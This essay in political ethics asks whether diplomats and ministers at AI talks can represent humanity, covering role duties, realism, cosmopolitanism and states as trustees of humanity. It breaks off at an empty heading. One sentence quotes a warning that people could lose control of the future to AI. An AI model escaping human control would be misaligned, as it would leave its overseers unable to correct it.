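# Can State Delegates Represent Humanity in AI Negotiations?

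## Whom does a state delegate represent at AI negotiations?

A state delegate is anyone who speaks for a state in a negotiation, from a foreign minister to a career diplomat. Governments appoint delegates, instruct them and judge their work. But in talks on artificial intelligence, delegates often claim to speak for humanity, or at least in its interest. Most delegates now have to say something about AI. In September 2026, 128 of the 194 speakers in the UN General Assembly's annual debate raised the subject, up from only five delegations four years earlier, according to the Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026).

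On 23 September, the UN Security Council held its first meeting on the safety risks of increasingly capable AI. China's permanent representative to the UN, Fu Cong, called AI the common wealth of all humanity and warned against letting it become a game for rich countries and rich people. Xinhua's *中方呼吁推动人工智能向上向善、造福人类* (2026) reported that in the same speech Fu attacked exclusive "small circles" in technology and defended each country's right to choose its own AI products. He also invited states to join the World AI Cooperation Organization, an intergovernmental body China had launched in Shanghai. Two months later, Fu again said that new technologies should benefit humanity and objected to "technological barriers", according to Xinhua's *Humanity should use, govern emerging technologies in responsible manner* (2026).

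The Chinese government does not publish its envoys' instructions, but these are its positions, and they suit a country that has spent years under American export controls. The appeal to humanity may still be sincere, since many small countries might gain from a wider choice of suppliers. But a listener could not tell from the speech alone whether the government had started from humanity's interest or its own.

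Some American instructions leaked. The day before the Council met, a State Department official emailed the staff who run US missions to UN bodies, telling them to replace "Artificial Intelligence" with "Super Intelligence" in all documents and positions because President Trump had just announced the new name. American representatives used the term in the Council the next day (ABC News, *US diplomats told to use term 'super intelligence' not 'artificial intelligence'*, 2026). In October, a cable extended the rule to the department's emails, speeches, websites and official titles (DiMolfetta and Heckman, *State Department orders 'super intelligence' wording across all official communications*, 2026). The change in wording is minor, but a government can also change its delegates' positions overnight.

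Delegates discuss AI in several UN forums, including the Security Council, the General Assembly and the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, which is open to all governments. A separate Independent International Scientific Panel on AI supplies expert advice. Outside the UN, delegates discuss AI at the summits that began at Bletchley Park in Britain in 2023, in the G20 group of large economies, the Council of Europe and the new organisation in Shanghai, and in direct talks between the United States and China.

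### Where a delegate's authority comes from

A delegate first needs credentials, a formal letter, normally from a head of state, head of government or foreign minister, confirming that the delegate represents that state. An ambassador to another country also needs that country's agreement, which it can refuse without giving a reason. Full powers are a separate document in which a state authorises a named person to negotiate or adopt a treaty, or to bind the state by signing one. Most texts negotiated on AI so far have been non-binding declarations, so full powers have mattered less than they would for a treaty.

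Credentials authorize a delegate to speak for a state, but only within the instructions, which are the positions and limits that the government sets before and during the talks. US law is unusually explicit about this. The United Nations Participation Act of 1945 (available on govinfo, the US government's publishing site) requires the country's representatives at the UN to follow the President's instructions "at all times" and vote as instructed. Under another provision there, the President also chooses up to five representatives for a session of the General Assembly, with the Senate's consent.

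A US cable of 16 July 2026 shows what a diplomat's instructions can contain. Washington had briefly barred people outside the United States from the AI company Anthropic's most advanced models, and European politicians had begun to talk of an American "kill switch". Reuters' *Marco Rubio tells diplomats to play down talk of US tech* (2026) reported that, in response, the cable gave diplomats worldwide talking points for rebutting the phrase and opposing "digital sovereignty" measures that restrict American firms. It also told them to advertise American AI products as the best available and to describe building rival systems from scratch as a waste of time and money. These instructions are ordinary commercial diplomacy, but they are an odd brief for a discussion of what AI should do for everyone.

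Delegates also report home on what they heard, and their governments decide whether to change their instructions. An article in The Foreign Service Journal (2013), the magazine of the American diplomats' association, treats objective reporting as a central professional duty, even when superiors would rather hear agreement. But a government can recall a delegate for reasons other than bad work. The article's cautionary example is the McCarthy era, when political pressure drove officers such as Jack Service and John Paton Davies out of the service for accurate reports on China.

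The *Vienna Convention on Diplomatic Relations* (1961) is the treaty behind much of this machinery. Eighty-one states attended the conference that produced it, and its central rules had by then been stable for over 200 years, according to the United Nations' *Vienna Convention on Diplomatic Relations*, a short legal history of the treaty. Under Article 3, the functions of a diplomatic mission include:

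- representing the sending state in the receiving state;
- protecting the interests of the sending state and its nationals there, within the limits of international law;
- negotiating with the receiving state's government;
- finding out about conditions in the receiving state by lawful means, and reporting home;
- promoting friendly relations between the two states and developing their economic, cultural and scientific ties.

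The list is not exhaustive, because the drafters introduced it with "inter alia". They had embassies in mind rather than AI summits, though Article 5 also allows an embassy's diplomats to represent their state at international organisations. Even so, the list does not seem to include representing humanity. International law limits what a mission may do for its own state, and friendly relations are a good that two states share, but neither amounts to a duty to people in general.

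One person can represent more than one state. Article 6 allows several states to accredit the same ambassador. *Diplomacy, Ethics and the National Interest* (Barder, 2010) describes another case, from 1986, when Barder was British ambassador in Warsaw. The twelve governments of the European Economic Community, the forerunner of the European Union, wanted to protest against Poland's persecution of a leader of the trade union Solidarity. They agreed on a message and chose Barder to deliver it. The Polish foreign minister asked whether he really spoke for all twelve or only for Mrs Thatcher, and Barder could answer that all twelve governments had agreed his instructions. A delegate can therefore represent a wider group if its members say so and agree on the message, but nobody has arranged this for humanity.

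A minister's position differs somewhat from a career diplomat's. A diplomat is a public servant who carries out policy and usually stays in the service when the government changes. A minister helps to make the policy, can settle a disputed point with a call to the head of government, and must defend the result before a parliament or an electorate. Treaty law reflects this difference by allowing foreign ministers, like heads of state and government, to act for their states without full powers. Borenstein and Peltz (2026) reported in *Heads of AI firms tell UN Security Council that it could be...* that Ed Miliband, the British foreign secretary, promised at the September meeting that Britain would put the control of AI at the heart of its G20 presidency in 2027. An ambassador could have relayed that promise but could hardly have made it. Michael Kratsios, who spoke for the United States, is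 the President's science adviser and fits neither description. Ministers have more discretion than diplomats, but they still act within a national government and can be removed only by the voters of one country.

### Being chosen, being answerable, doing good

"Represent" has several meanings, and the dispute over delegates gets confused when people switch between them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Political Representation* outlines four kinds of representation that the political theorist Hanna Pitkin distinguished in *The Concept of Representation* (1967). Formalistic representation concerns institutional arrangements and has two dimensions, authorisation, which is how a representative gets the position, and accountability, which is how the represented can respond to what the representative does. Substantive representation means acting in the interest of the represented. Descriptive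 representation means resembling them, and symbolic representation means standing for them, much as a flag does.

An elected minister with full formal authority may serve voters badly, while a stranger with no authority may do them a great deal of good. At AI talks, a state delegate formally answers almost entirely to their own government, which grants their authority and can withdraw it. The one sanction available to outsiders is in Article 9 of the *Vienna Convention on Diplomatic Relations*, which lets a host state declare a diplomat unwelcome at any time and without explanation. Only a government can use that power, not a villager whose livelihood depends on the outcome of the talks. So if delegates represent humanity more than symbolically, it will have to be in Pitkin's substantive sense, by acting in people's interests.

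Political theory has two standard answers to the question of whose judgement a representative should follow. An instructed agent must voice the wishes of those who sent them, while an independent representative uses their own judgement of what is good for the represented. The literature calls these the "delegate" and "trustee" models, but "instructed agent" is the safer term here because a state delegate could in principle be either. The classic defence of independence is Burke's *Speech to the Electors of Bristol*, which he gave on 3 November 1774 after winning one of the city's two seats in the House of Commons. Henry Cruger, who had won the other, held that voters' instructions should bind their member. Burke argued that a member should give constituents' wishes great weight, but owes them judgement as well as industry, and betrays them by sacrificing that judgement to their opinion.

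Edmund Burke argued that government is a matter of reason rather than will, and that binding instructions make it pointless for representatives to reason together. Such instructions settle the decision before the discussion, and the people who decide may be three hundred miles from those who hear the arguments. Burke's complaint also applies to diplomats who must wait for instructions from their capitals.

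But Burke was making this argument about members of Parliament, not diplomats. He described Parliament as an assembly of "one Nation, with one Interest, that of the whole", and said that whoever wins in Bristol becomes a member of Parliament rather than a member of Bristol. He contrasted this with "a Congress of Ambassadors from different and hostile interests", where each acts as agent and advocate against the others. Members are independent because of the kind of body they have joined, and ambassadors are his example of people who lack that independence. He also knew the agent's role at first hand, because New York's colonial assembly had chosen him as its agent in London in 1770.

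A delegate who wants to quote Burke in favour of speaking for humanity has to extend his argument. The best passage for this is near the end of the speech, where Burke observes that Bristol is part of a nation and the nation part of an empire, and that members must consider, compare and if possible reconcile all these interests. The delegate could argue that the nation is also part of humanity. One difficulty is that a parliament can bind the whole country by majority vote, and no AI forum has that power over the world. Another is that humanity may not have "one interest" in AI, since some countries sell it and others buy it. Burke's own career also shows that voters can reject a representative who acts independently. His independence so annoyed Bristol that he could not have won there in 1780, and he withdrew from the poll and took a safe seat elsewhere.

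### Three tests

Pitkin and Burke between them supply three separate things to ask about a delegate who claims to represent humanity.

Under the authorisation test, a delegate represents humanity if humanity authorises the delegate and can hold the delegate to account. This test applies the formal part of Pitkin's theory of representation to humanity as a whole.

The aim test is whether the delegate aims at humanity's good. In Burke's account, a member of Parliament is supposed to aim at the good of the whole, while an ambassador is supposed to aim at the good of one party.

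The outcome test: does the result of the talks serve humanity's good, whatever anyone intended?

The global common good here means what serves people everywhere, including those with no voice at the talks, without favouring any nationality. This working definition leaves open how to weigh a loss in one place against a gain in another.

A delegate who passes one test may still fail the others. John Sawers, formerly Britain's ambassador to the UN, claimed of his time there, in a remark Barder uses as his epigraph, that "We weren't there advancing our national interests" but promoting a global system in everybody's interest. If that is accurate, Sawers met the aim test with no mandate from anyone outside Britain. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, told the Security Council that all countries could support a ban on using AI to develop biological weapons, according to Xinhua's *UN meeting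 calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026). A delegate might back such a ban purely because their own government fears an attack. That delegate would fail on authorisation and aim but might still help bring about something very good for humanity.

The tests also differ in how easy they are to apply. Documents show what authority a delegate has, but not what the delegate aims to do. Speeches are poor evidence of aims because it is easy to invoke humanity. Outcomes can eventually be observed, but judging them means guessing what would have happened without the agreement.

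### Who counts as humanity

A delegate's compatriots are part of humanity, so serving them is part of representing humanity, though usually a small part. Even for an Indian or Chinese delegate, more than four in five of the world's people are foreigners. The ambassadors of El Salvador and Estonia co-chair the UN's Global Dialogue, and Estonia has about 1.4 million people. Whether it is right to favour compatriots is a separate question about the ethics of the diplomat's role.

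Even all the delegations together do not quite represent everyone. The United Nations promises on its *Global Dialogue on AI Governance* site that "every country has a seat at the table". Each country's seat goes to its government, and some governments do not speak for the people they rule. Dictatorships do not need their subjects' consent, and a persecuted minority may be represented by the government that persecutes it. Stateless people fall outside the system altogether, because under Article 3 a mission protects the sending state "and its nationals", and no country recognises stateless people as its nationals.

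Future generations also have a good deal at stake in AI negotiations, but they can neither authorise a delegate nor punish one. Borenstein and Peltz report that Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, warned the Security Council that "We could lose control of the future to AI". If he is right, most of the people with something at stake have not been born.

Scholars of international relations disagree about how much to expect delegates to do for any of these people. Realists hold that states put security and power first because there is no authority above them. They would interpret Fu's appeal to humanity as national policy in polite language, and would expect delegates to fail the aim test whenever the stakes are high. Liberal institutionalists agree that states are self-interested, but think that rules, monitoring and repeated dealings let them cooperate. On this view, delegates could keep failing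 the aim test and still pass the outcome test if institutions are well designed.

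## Is it right for a diplomat or minister to put the nation first?

Many realists both expect delegates to pursue their own country's good and think they ought to. A private citizen who gives her savings to strangers abroad is generous, but a finance minister who gave them her country's savings would be abusing her office. The difference comes from role morality, the permissions and duties a person has because of their office.

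The usual case for putting the nation first goes roughly like this:

1. People who take an office acquire duties that they would not otherwise have.
2. Citizens entrust some of their interests to the officials who negotiate for them.
3. Officials have no right to be generous with what belongs to other people.
4. So when the interests of compatriots and foreigners conflict, a delegate should put compatriots first.

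The premises don't fully support the conclusion. They imply that a delegate should not give away her compatriots' interests, but not that she may do whatever she likes to foreigners on her compatriots' behalf.

### Duties that come with an office

Philosophers disagree about why an office should bind anyone. In *Role Obligations* (1994), Michael Hardimon argued that the duties of a role are central to morality. He defined a role obligation as a moral requirement that attaches to an institutional role and takes its content from the role's function. His definition, as Simmons quotes it in *External Justifications and Institutional Roles* (1996), adds that the requirement's "normative force flows from the role". The two disagreed most over this clause. Simmons defended the older view that an institution's rules bind people only if something outside the institution, such as a promise, makes them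 binding.

A diplomat has duties on either view, since she applied for the job and agreed to its terms. But a promise to one person does not cancel duties to everyone else. Promising to help a friend move house, for example, does not make it permissible to run over a cyclist on the way. Sciaraffa argues that role duties can also come from identifying with a role. People who identify with a role find meaning and self-determination in performing it, and fair play then helps to turn its duties into moral ones. This fits many career diplomats well. But people have also taken pride in terrible jobs, so pride in a role is a poor guide to the limits of its duties.

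Ermolao Barbaro, a Venetian humanist who represented his republic in Milan and Rome, held that an ambassador's first duty, like any other government servant's, is to try to preserve and enlarge his own state in everything he does, says, advises or even thinks. The ambassador must also carry out orders that contradict his convictions. Barbaro wrote this in *On the Office of the Diplomat*, which Maxson (2018), in *Ermolao Barbaro*, dates to about 1489–93 and describes as the first European treatise on the resident ambassador, an envoy who stayed at a foreign court rather than leaving after a single piece of business.

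Half a century earlier, the canon lawyer Bernard de Rosier took a quite different view in a handbook for ambassadors, which he wrote in 1435–6 during a mission to Castile. *Ambassadorial Deontology* (Faitini and Fedele 2021) reports that he thought ambassadors dealt with particular rulers on particular business but served the common good of the "whole world", and that this was why they enjoyed inviolability. Hardly anyone read the handbook, because it stayed in manuscript until 1906. But if a working envoy could understand the office this way, national partiality is not part of the very idea of an ambassador. Under Hardimon's definition, a role's duties depend on its function, which people can change.

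### What the realists claimed

The best-known modern version of Barbaro's view comes from the American realist Hans Morgenthau. In *Politics Among Nations*, Morgenthau (1978) accepted that an individual may sacrifice himself for a principle and let justice be done even if the world perishes. But he argued that a state has no right to make that choice for the people who depend on it. He borrowed Lincoln's distinction between "official duty", which for Morgenthau meant acting in the national interest, and the "personal wish" to see one's own values prevail everywhere.

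Morgenthau also distrusted good intentions. He thought Neville Chamberlain sincerely wanted peace and happiness for everyone but helped make the Second World War inevitable, while Churchill's narrower motives led to better policies. If he was right, a delegate can pass the aim test and still bring about a terrible outcome. But two prime ministers are a small sample, and Morgenthau conceded that good motives protect against deliberately bad policies. Cristol (2009) argues in *Morgenthau vs. Morgenthau* that Morgenthau never meant his theory to be amoral, and that the famous chapter containing these remarks distorts his wider thought.

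George Kennan, the American diplomat behind the Cold War policy of containment, compared governments to lawyers and doctors. In *Morality and Foreign Policy* (1985), he called government "an agent, not a principal". Its main obligation is to the interests of the society it represents: military security, the integrity of political life and the well-being of the people. He thought a government needs no moral justification for pursuing these interests.

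One objection is that many citizens would gladly give up a little money to save lives abroad. Kennan answered that a government owes its duty to the interests of the whole society, not to the moral impulses of some of its members, who can say what they like as private individuals. This answer is strongest when the sacrifice is large and few people want it, and weaker if most citizens would be ashamed of what their delegates do on their behalf.

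Kennan also attached conditions. A government must conceive of national security reasonably, and if it denies other countries' security needs the legitimacy it claims for its own, it becomes open to moral reproach again. He was wary of noble talk, remarking that "whenever one has the agreeable sensation of being impressively moral, one probably is not". Yet Crisis Magazine's *Mr. X Abandons Containment*, a critical commentary on his views, quotes him giving priority to averting "two apocalyptic catastrophes" that threatened mankind, nuclear war and the ruin of the natural environment. So a follower of Kennan could usually put the nation first and still give priority to preventing a catastrophe from AI.

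### The comparison with defence lawyers

Kennan's lawyer analogy suggests a more ambitious argument. A defence lawyer may work single-mindedly for a guilty client because a prosecutor works just as hard on the other side and a court decides between them. If every delegate works that way for their own country, perhaps none of them has to look after humanity, because the process as a whole will do it.

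*Balancing, Shielding, Filtering* (Russell, 2025) describes how far lawyers have taken their duty to a client. In 1973, police in upstate New York caught a murderer, Robert Garrow. He told his lawyers, Frank Armani and Francis Belge, that he had also killed two missing teenagers, and where he had hidden the bodies. The lawyers went into the woods, confirmed the story and told nobody for months, even when the victims' parents came to Armani for information. Many people were outraged, but a judge and a professional committee both praised Belge for meeting his obligations as an attorney.

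According to Russell, the philosopher Arthur Applbaum has made the most thorough attempt to debunk such appeals to roles. In *Ethics for Adversaries*, Applbaum (2000) discusses professions, such as government, law and business, whose members claim permission to treat people in ways that would otherwise be wrong. He thinks the claim usually fails. In a passage Russell quotes, he concludes that institutions "ordinarily cannot mint moral permissions to do what otherwise would be prohibited". All the reasons that apply to other people still apply to the person in the role.

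Applbaum also doesn't think that describing an act differently can justify it. A delegate who deliberately misleads another delegation about the dangers of an AI system has still misled people, and calling it negotiation makes no difference to the patients or pilots who then rely on the system.

Applbaum may be too strict, and a good enough adversary system may excuse its advocates. But diplomacy is not much like a criminal court, where a defence lawyer can leave the verdict to a judge and jury who owe nothing to either side. AI talks have a chair, but no chair can impose a fair settlement on the United States or China. Under the consensus rule, participating states adopt a decision only if none of them formally objects, so the delegates who argue for their states also decide the outcome.

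The advocates in a negotiation are also unevenly matched. A large delegation can send engineers and lawyers to every parallel session, while a small one has to choose which to miss. A powerful government can offer market access or threaten sanctions, which may change the other side's position without any argument about the merits. Criminal trials can be uneven too, because rich defendants hire better lawyers, but a court can at least appoint a lawyer for a defendant who has none.

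People with no delegate, such as the stateless and future generations, are a bigger problem for the adversary argument. A prosecutor need not make the defendant's case because someone else will, but nobody is making the case for these people, so a delegate cannot use that excuse for ignoring them.

The comparison suits some countries better than others. Russell compares Garrow's lawyers with Nick Naylor, the fictional tobacco lobbyist in the film *Thank You for Smoking*, who argues that if a child murderer deserves a defence then so do multinational corporations. Russell replies that loyal advocacy matters most for a person who faces the coercive power of the criminal law, and much less for a large company that wants to make more money. A delegate from a small country that must buy all its AI abroad is in something like the defence lawyer's position, while one whose country's companies dominate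 the market has more in common with Naylor.

So delegates are still responsible for the results of the process. The more modest point remains that a delegate's compatriots have trusted her with interests that are not hers to give away.

### Rival ideas of the diplomat's job

Diplomats disagree about whether diplomacy is a contest. Barder contrasts two former British ambassadors. Christopher Meyer, who served in Washington before the Iraq war, called his book on diplomacy *Getting Our Way*. Oliver Miles, who reviewed it, had found as ambassador in Athens that the Greek ambassador in London had the agenda most like his own. Miles concluded that diplomacy is usually about getting the best for both sides.

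Barder had learned a third attitude in the old Colonial Office, which taught its officials to put the interests of colonial peoples before Britain's. This is an official's account, and colonial subjects might describe the office differently. When Barder moved to the Diplomatic Service, he found that officials could object that a policy would fail or that someone would find out about it, but hardly ever that it was morally wrong.

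Barder's example of the clash is a proposal to spend British aid on an African dam. The dam would create thousands of jobs for British workers and please the African government, but the same money would save more lives if spent on clinics and rural hospitals. He expected the Foreign Office to favour the dam and Britain's then aid department to favour the clinics. By law, the aid department could spend money only on reducing poverty. Its officials served the British government as much as any ambassador did, but Parliament had told them to put poor foreigners first. So whether national officials must put their own country first in a given decision depends partly on what that country has asked them to do.

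Barder ended up close to cosmopolitanism, the view that people matter equally whatever their nationality. His rule is that diplomats should do as much good as they can for as many people as they can, whatever their passports, though he accepted that fellow citizens will get some priority in practice. He did not say how much priority, and the dam would be permissible only if the preference for compatriots were large enough.

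The difficulty for a cosmopolitan diplomat is that she may not be authorised to act as one. Her bargaining power comes only from her country, whose people may not want her to use it to help whoever would benefit most. Barder faced this problem in Warsaw, where he and some colleagues gave moral support to Solidarity. He wondered whether British taxpayers were really paying them to work for the benefit of the Poles, and found no comfortable answer, although his government had encouraged him.

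Stanley Hoffmann, a Harvard scholar of international relations, took a more moderate position. In *The Political Ethics of International Relations*, a lecture in memory of Morgenthau, Hoffmann (1988) rejected the idea that statesmen merely do what they must. States choose their goals, and their values help determine what they count as the national interest. A minister who says the national interest left her no choice has therefore already chosen what to count as part of it. Hoffmann held that the moral code in foreign policy is much the same as in private life, though a statesman has less room to act on it.

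Hoffmann was especially hard on the sociologist Max Weber, who thought a German statesman could look no further than the German national interest. Hoffmann argued that Weber treated Germany's goals as absolute even though he had no reason to rank them above any other country's.

But Hoffmann did not expect statesmen to become pure cosmopolitans. He thought that states were still valuable to their people and that no statesman could neglect to defend his own. He wanted leaders to defend their country's interests while building a better world order, a strategy he called "transformism". This is sensible when the two aims are compatible, but Hoffmann's lecture gives a minister little help when they conflict. He admitted that turning his principles into concrete suggestions was a different matter.

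### Favouring compatriots and harming foreigners

Much of this dispute gets easier if we distinguish favouring compatriots from harming outsiders. A mother may pay for piano lessons for her own child and not for the neighbours' child, but she may not injure the neighbours' child to improve her own child's chances in a competition.

The case for partiality rests on what citizens have entrusted to an official, and citizens cannot permit an official to do for them what they may not do themselves. No citizen may sell a machine while hiding a fault that could kill the buyer, so citizens cannot authorise a delegate to arrange such a sale, however many of them would profit. By contrast, a delegate who declines to share her country's computing power with poorer countries does not injure them, though she may be ungenerous, or even unfair if her country owes them a share.

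Many defenders of official loyalty accept a limit of this kind. Kennan thought some of the strongest moral duties are prohibitions, like those in the Ten Commandments. Michael Quinlan, a senior British civil servant, thought it foolish to judge people at work without regard to their roles, but Russell notes that Quinlan still expected them to be honest and to avoid hurting others needlessly.

On Russell's own "filtering" model, a legitimate role requires or permits its holder to set aside some reasons for or against an act, but not others. He rejects both the view that an official should weigh all the reasons as if she had no office and the view that the rules of her office settle everything. In an example he takes from the philosopher Joseph Raz, a soldier ordered to seize a tradesman's van should obey, even if he thinks the order is a mistake, but he should refuse an order to torture the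 tradesman. By analogy, a trade negotiator can probably set aside a foreign company's lost sales, but it is much harder to believe that she can set aside foreign deaths.

### An order to block a reporting rule

Suppose a delegate comes from a country whose companies sell medical AI to hospitals worldwide. She is negotiating a rule that would require developers to tell every participating government about a serious failure within three days. One company's system has recommended fatal doses, and the company fixed it at home weeks before warning hospitals abroad. The delegate believes the rule would prevent such deaths, but her government tells her to block it because the reports would invite lawsuits and help foreign competitors. The talks require consensus, so her objection alone would block the rule.

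If the rule required her country only to pay for a safety office abroad, refusing would withhold a benefit. Here the danger comes from her own country's products, and silence prevents customers from protecting themselves, which is much closer to doing harm. But she only believes that the rule would save lives. Her government may know that early reports would show attackers how to exploit a fault before hospitals could repair it, in which case lives would be at risk with or without the rule.

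**Arguing internally.** She should first try to change the instructions. This doesn't weaken democratic accountability and may strengthen it, because ministers who answer to voters will then decide with a better idea of the consequences. She can also suggest a way to address the objection, such as confidential reports to regulators, with publication only after a repair.

A diplomat who gives unwelcome advice bears most of the risk herself. The Foreign Service Journal (2013) warns that political leaders tend to value personal loyalty, so career officials who bring them unwelcome opinions risk adverse consequences. Barder is slightly more encouraging, since in his experience even an honourable failure could earn a diplomat some credit. But when he left his last African post, he sent home a despatch making the moral and practical case for urgent action to stop the continent's decline, and the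 Foreign Office hastily binned it.

**Using discretion.** If the government repeats the order, it may still leave her some choices. She could state the objection without recruiting other countries to it, ask for an adjournment, or say which amendments her government might accept. In Russell's discussion of Naylor, an official can defend an act that her role strictly requires by pointing to the role. If the role only permits the act, she is open to criticism because she could have done the job differently. A delegate who could have made a mild objection is therefore responsible for choosing a crushing one.

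A diplomat who uses her discretion remains largely accountable as long as she would be willing to report home exactly what she did. If she argues badly on purpose, she becomes much less accountable, because ministers will think that she is carrying out their policy and voters will have no way of finding out who changed it.

**Resigning** takes her out of the decision and leaves it with the elected government. If she explains herself publicly without betraying confidences, voters may learn of a policy they would otherwise never have heard about. But she may not save anyone, because her deputy can deliver the objection the next morning, and the ministry will have lost the person most likely to dissent next time. She could also ask for a different post. Quinlan thought that some temperaments and roles "had better not combine", which need not discredit either.

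She could defy her instructions by saying nothing when the chair asks for objections. The rule would pass, but if it were non-binding, her government could disown it within hours. In a democracy, this option has by far the most serious drawbacks. An unelected official would be overriding the policy of an elected government, and voters could not remove her. Other officials have strong convictions too, some of them appalling, and it is hard to justify her defiance without also justifying theirs. Other governments would also learn that her country's delegates do not reliably speak for it.

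Raz's example of the soldier illustrates that an official should refuse some orders. An order to block a rule is not obviously one of them when honest people disagree about how many lives the rule would save. Open defiance seems defensible only if obeying would almost certainly lead to deaths, milder methods have failed and defiance would save people. She might meet that standard if she discovered that her government knew of a particular fault that was killing patients and was blocking the rule to hide it. The democratic objection to defiance would also be weaker in that case, because voters cannot approve or punish what their government hides from them.

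She may also decide to stay and deliver the objection. On Applbaum's view, her role would not excuse her if she was right about the deaths. Russell would accept that an official can sometimes be right to follow her role despite strong reasons not to, and still feel uneasy because those reasons remain. That defence gets weaker the more confident she is that people will die. If she is very confident, she should probably let someone else deliver the objection.

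When a delegate from a dictatorship defies her government, she doesn't override the voters, since they never had a real say. But her government might imprison her for it, and she can hardly have a duty to risk that for every useful safety rule.

### What a minister cannot leave to others

Russell's example of a well-run division of duties comes from Canada. In November 2007, the nuclear reactor at Chalk River in Ontario closed for maintenance, and inspectors found that its cooling pumps lacked earthquake-safe emergency generators. The reactor produced isotopes for medical scans and cancer treatment, and hospitals soon ran short. Linda Keen, the head of the nuclear regulator, refused to let it reopen without the generators. She estimated the risk of a major failure at one in a thousand, a thousand times the limit set by international standards.

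Keen said the law allowed her to consider only nuclear safety, and that Parliament was the right body to weigh safety against the need for isotopes. The House of Commons voted unanimously to restart the reactor. Russell thinks Keen was right to refuse and Parliament was right to overrule her.

A diplomat can sometimes reason as Keen did, on the grounds that weighing foreign lives against national advantage is someone else's job. That job belongs to the minister who helps write the diplomat's instructions. Before she signs an order to block the reporting rule, she has to find out how many people abroad might die without it and compare that with what her own country would lose under the rule. She must give any delegate who objects a fair hearing, and if officials are too frightened to object, that is partly her fault. Afterwards she has to defend the decision to her parliament, and she cannot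 say she was following instructions, because she helped write them.

The division is less clear in practice. According to Barder, diplomats in the capital write most of the instructions sent to diplomats abroad, and few of the exchanges reach a minister. An official who drafts the order to block the rule shares the minister's responsibility for it, even if the official never attends the talks.

A minister might reply that she is also an agent, and the voters are her client. Barder doubted that ministers who depend on domestic votes would generally obey his cosmopolitan rule. They may well be entitled to favour their own voters by a wide margin. But the fear of losing an election explains a decision to let foreigners die without justifying it, and the voters themselves had no right to sell dangerous machines without a warning. If her cabinet colleagues outvote her, the minister faces much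 the same choice as the delegate, between defending a policy she thinks wrong and resigning. Her resignation is likely to have more effect than the delegate's, since she can explain it in parliament and her colleagues may need her vote. Whether she owes foreigners anything beyond protection from harm depends partly on what her state owes them.

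## Do governments themselves owe duties to people outside their borders?

If a state has duties to foreigners, then a minister who looks after their interests is doing her job, and so is the diplomat who carries out her instructions. Both would have to choose between their country and humanity less often. In 2013 the Israeli international lawyer Eyal Benvenisti revived an old argument that states do have such duties, calling states "trustees of humanity". In ordinary law, a trustee controls property but must manage it for someone else's benefit.

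### Benvenisti's argument

In *Sovereigns as Trustees of Humanity* (2013), Benvenisti starts from the interdependence of states. He compares sovereignty in the past to owning a large estate separated from its neighbours by rivers or deserts, and sovereignty today to owning a small apartment in a crowded high-rise shared by two hundred families, none of whom can move out.

Self-government seemed fair when the people who made a law were roughly the people who lived under it. But as Benvenisti wrote in a summary for an *AJIL Symposium* (2013), governments now make everyday regulatory decisions that shape the lives of people far away, who have no meaningful say in them, either directly or through their own governments. AI fits this description well. When a large country decides how much testing a medical model needs, in practice it also decides for hospitals abroad that buy the model, and their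 patients cannot vote against the minister responsible.

Benvenisti offers three moral grounds for thinking that states owe duties to outsiders. The first is self-determination. People cannot run their own lives if foreign governments decide much of what happens to them, so anyone who values self-determination has a reason to object when nations exercise it only among themselves. The second is the equal moral worth of all individuals, which obliges a government to justify treating foreigners differently. The third is that the earth belongs to everyone, so a state owes others an explanation for keeping part of it to itself. Benvenisti traces this idea to Cicero, who compared the world to a theatre where people are entitled to their seats only during the show.

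The argument from the earth seems the least useful for AI. It might apply to the minerals in computer chips, but not to the software, which people built. The argument from self-determination fits much better, because it depends on one country's power over another's choices, whatever the source of that power.

From these grounds Benvenisti derives what he calls minimal obligations. A state must:

- take foreigners' interests into account when it makes and carries out policy;
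- give a voice in its decisions to everyone its policies affect;
- accommodate foreign interests when this costs the state nothing, and perhaps accept some costs in a catastrophe.

These duties apply to legislatures, governments and courts, with or without a treaty. They also apply when other states do not reciprocate, although a government may consider that when deciding what to do.

### What the duties leave out

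Benvenisti asks governments to consider foreigners' interests, but not to give them the same weight as citizens' interests. Suppose a safety rule would cost a country's companies $50 million and spare people abroad $5 billion in losses. An impartial government would accept the rule. Under the minimal duties, a government must find out about the $5 billion and listen to the people who stand to lose it, but it may refuse the rule unless the losses amount to a catastrophe. Benvenisti thinks states may have good reasons to put their citizens first, and he worries about imposing global burdens before states have any way of sharing them.

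He was not proposing redistribution either. In *The Paradoxes of Sovereigns as Trustees of Humanity* (2015), he objected that global taxes to benefit the poor would still treat them as objects rather than agents. He mainly wanted people to have a voice and be able to hold foreign decision-makers to account.

The duty to accommodate foreigners when a government loses nothing by doing so is harder to apply in a negotiation than it looks. Delegates often hold back a concession they could make at no loss because they hope to get something in return. If giving up a bargaining chip counts as a loss, the duty almost never applies in negotiations. Otherwise, a conscientious government has to give away such concessions while its rivals trade theirs. Benvenisti's allowance for reciprocity might let a government hold out for a while, but the duty would then depend more on how others behave than he suggests.

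### Criddle and Fox-Decent's alternative

Law professors Evan Criddle and Evan Fox-Decent defend a related theory in their book *Fiduciaries of Humanity*. A fiduciary is someone who must use power over other people's affairs for those people's benefit, as a guardian must. According to William & Mary Law School's summary, their thesis is that states hold sovereignty as trustees for their own nationals and for foreign nationals subject to their jurisdiction. Under this theory, a state's claim to sovereignty depends on meeting certain legal obligations. Some of these, such as the prohibitions on torture and military aggression, bind even states that never agreed to them. In a later article, Criddle and Fox-Decent (2018) added that a public act is legitimate only if it can be understood as done on behalf of the people subject to it.

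Criddle and Fox-Decent set a more demanding condition for a state's authority than Benvenisti does. In their view, a government that tortures fails at what entitles it to govern, and no benefit to its citizens can make up for that. But their theory seems to cover fewer foreigners, because it bases a state's duties on its power over a person, whereas Benvenisti extends them to anyone a policy affects. A foreigner in an American prison is clearly subject to American authority, but a patient in Nairobi whose hospital uses American software probably isn't, even if a decision in Washington determines whether the software is safe.

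Criddle and Fox-Decent's theory can cover that patient in another way, because they hold that international institutions are fiduciaries too. In *R2H and the Prospects For Peace* (2018), the legal philosopher David Luban notes that they focus on international organisations, while Benvenisti focuses on states. In AI talks, their theory may therefore apply more to what a UN body owes humanity than to what each government should tell its delegate.

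Luban also reports Ethan Leib and Stephen Galoob's objection that fiduciaries must give priority to their beneficiaries' interests when they deliberate, while international law requires only that states comply, whatever their reasons. Criddle and Fox-Decent replied that the objection rests on an inaccurate model of fiduciary relations. If Leib and Galoob are right, a state could obey every rule and still fail the aim test because its officials never considered foreigners' interests.

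### What the International Court of Justice said

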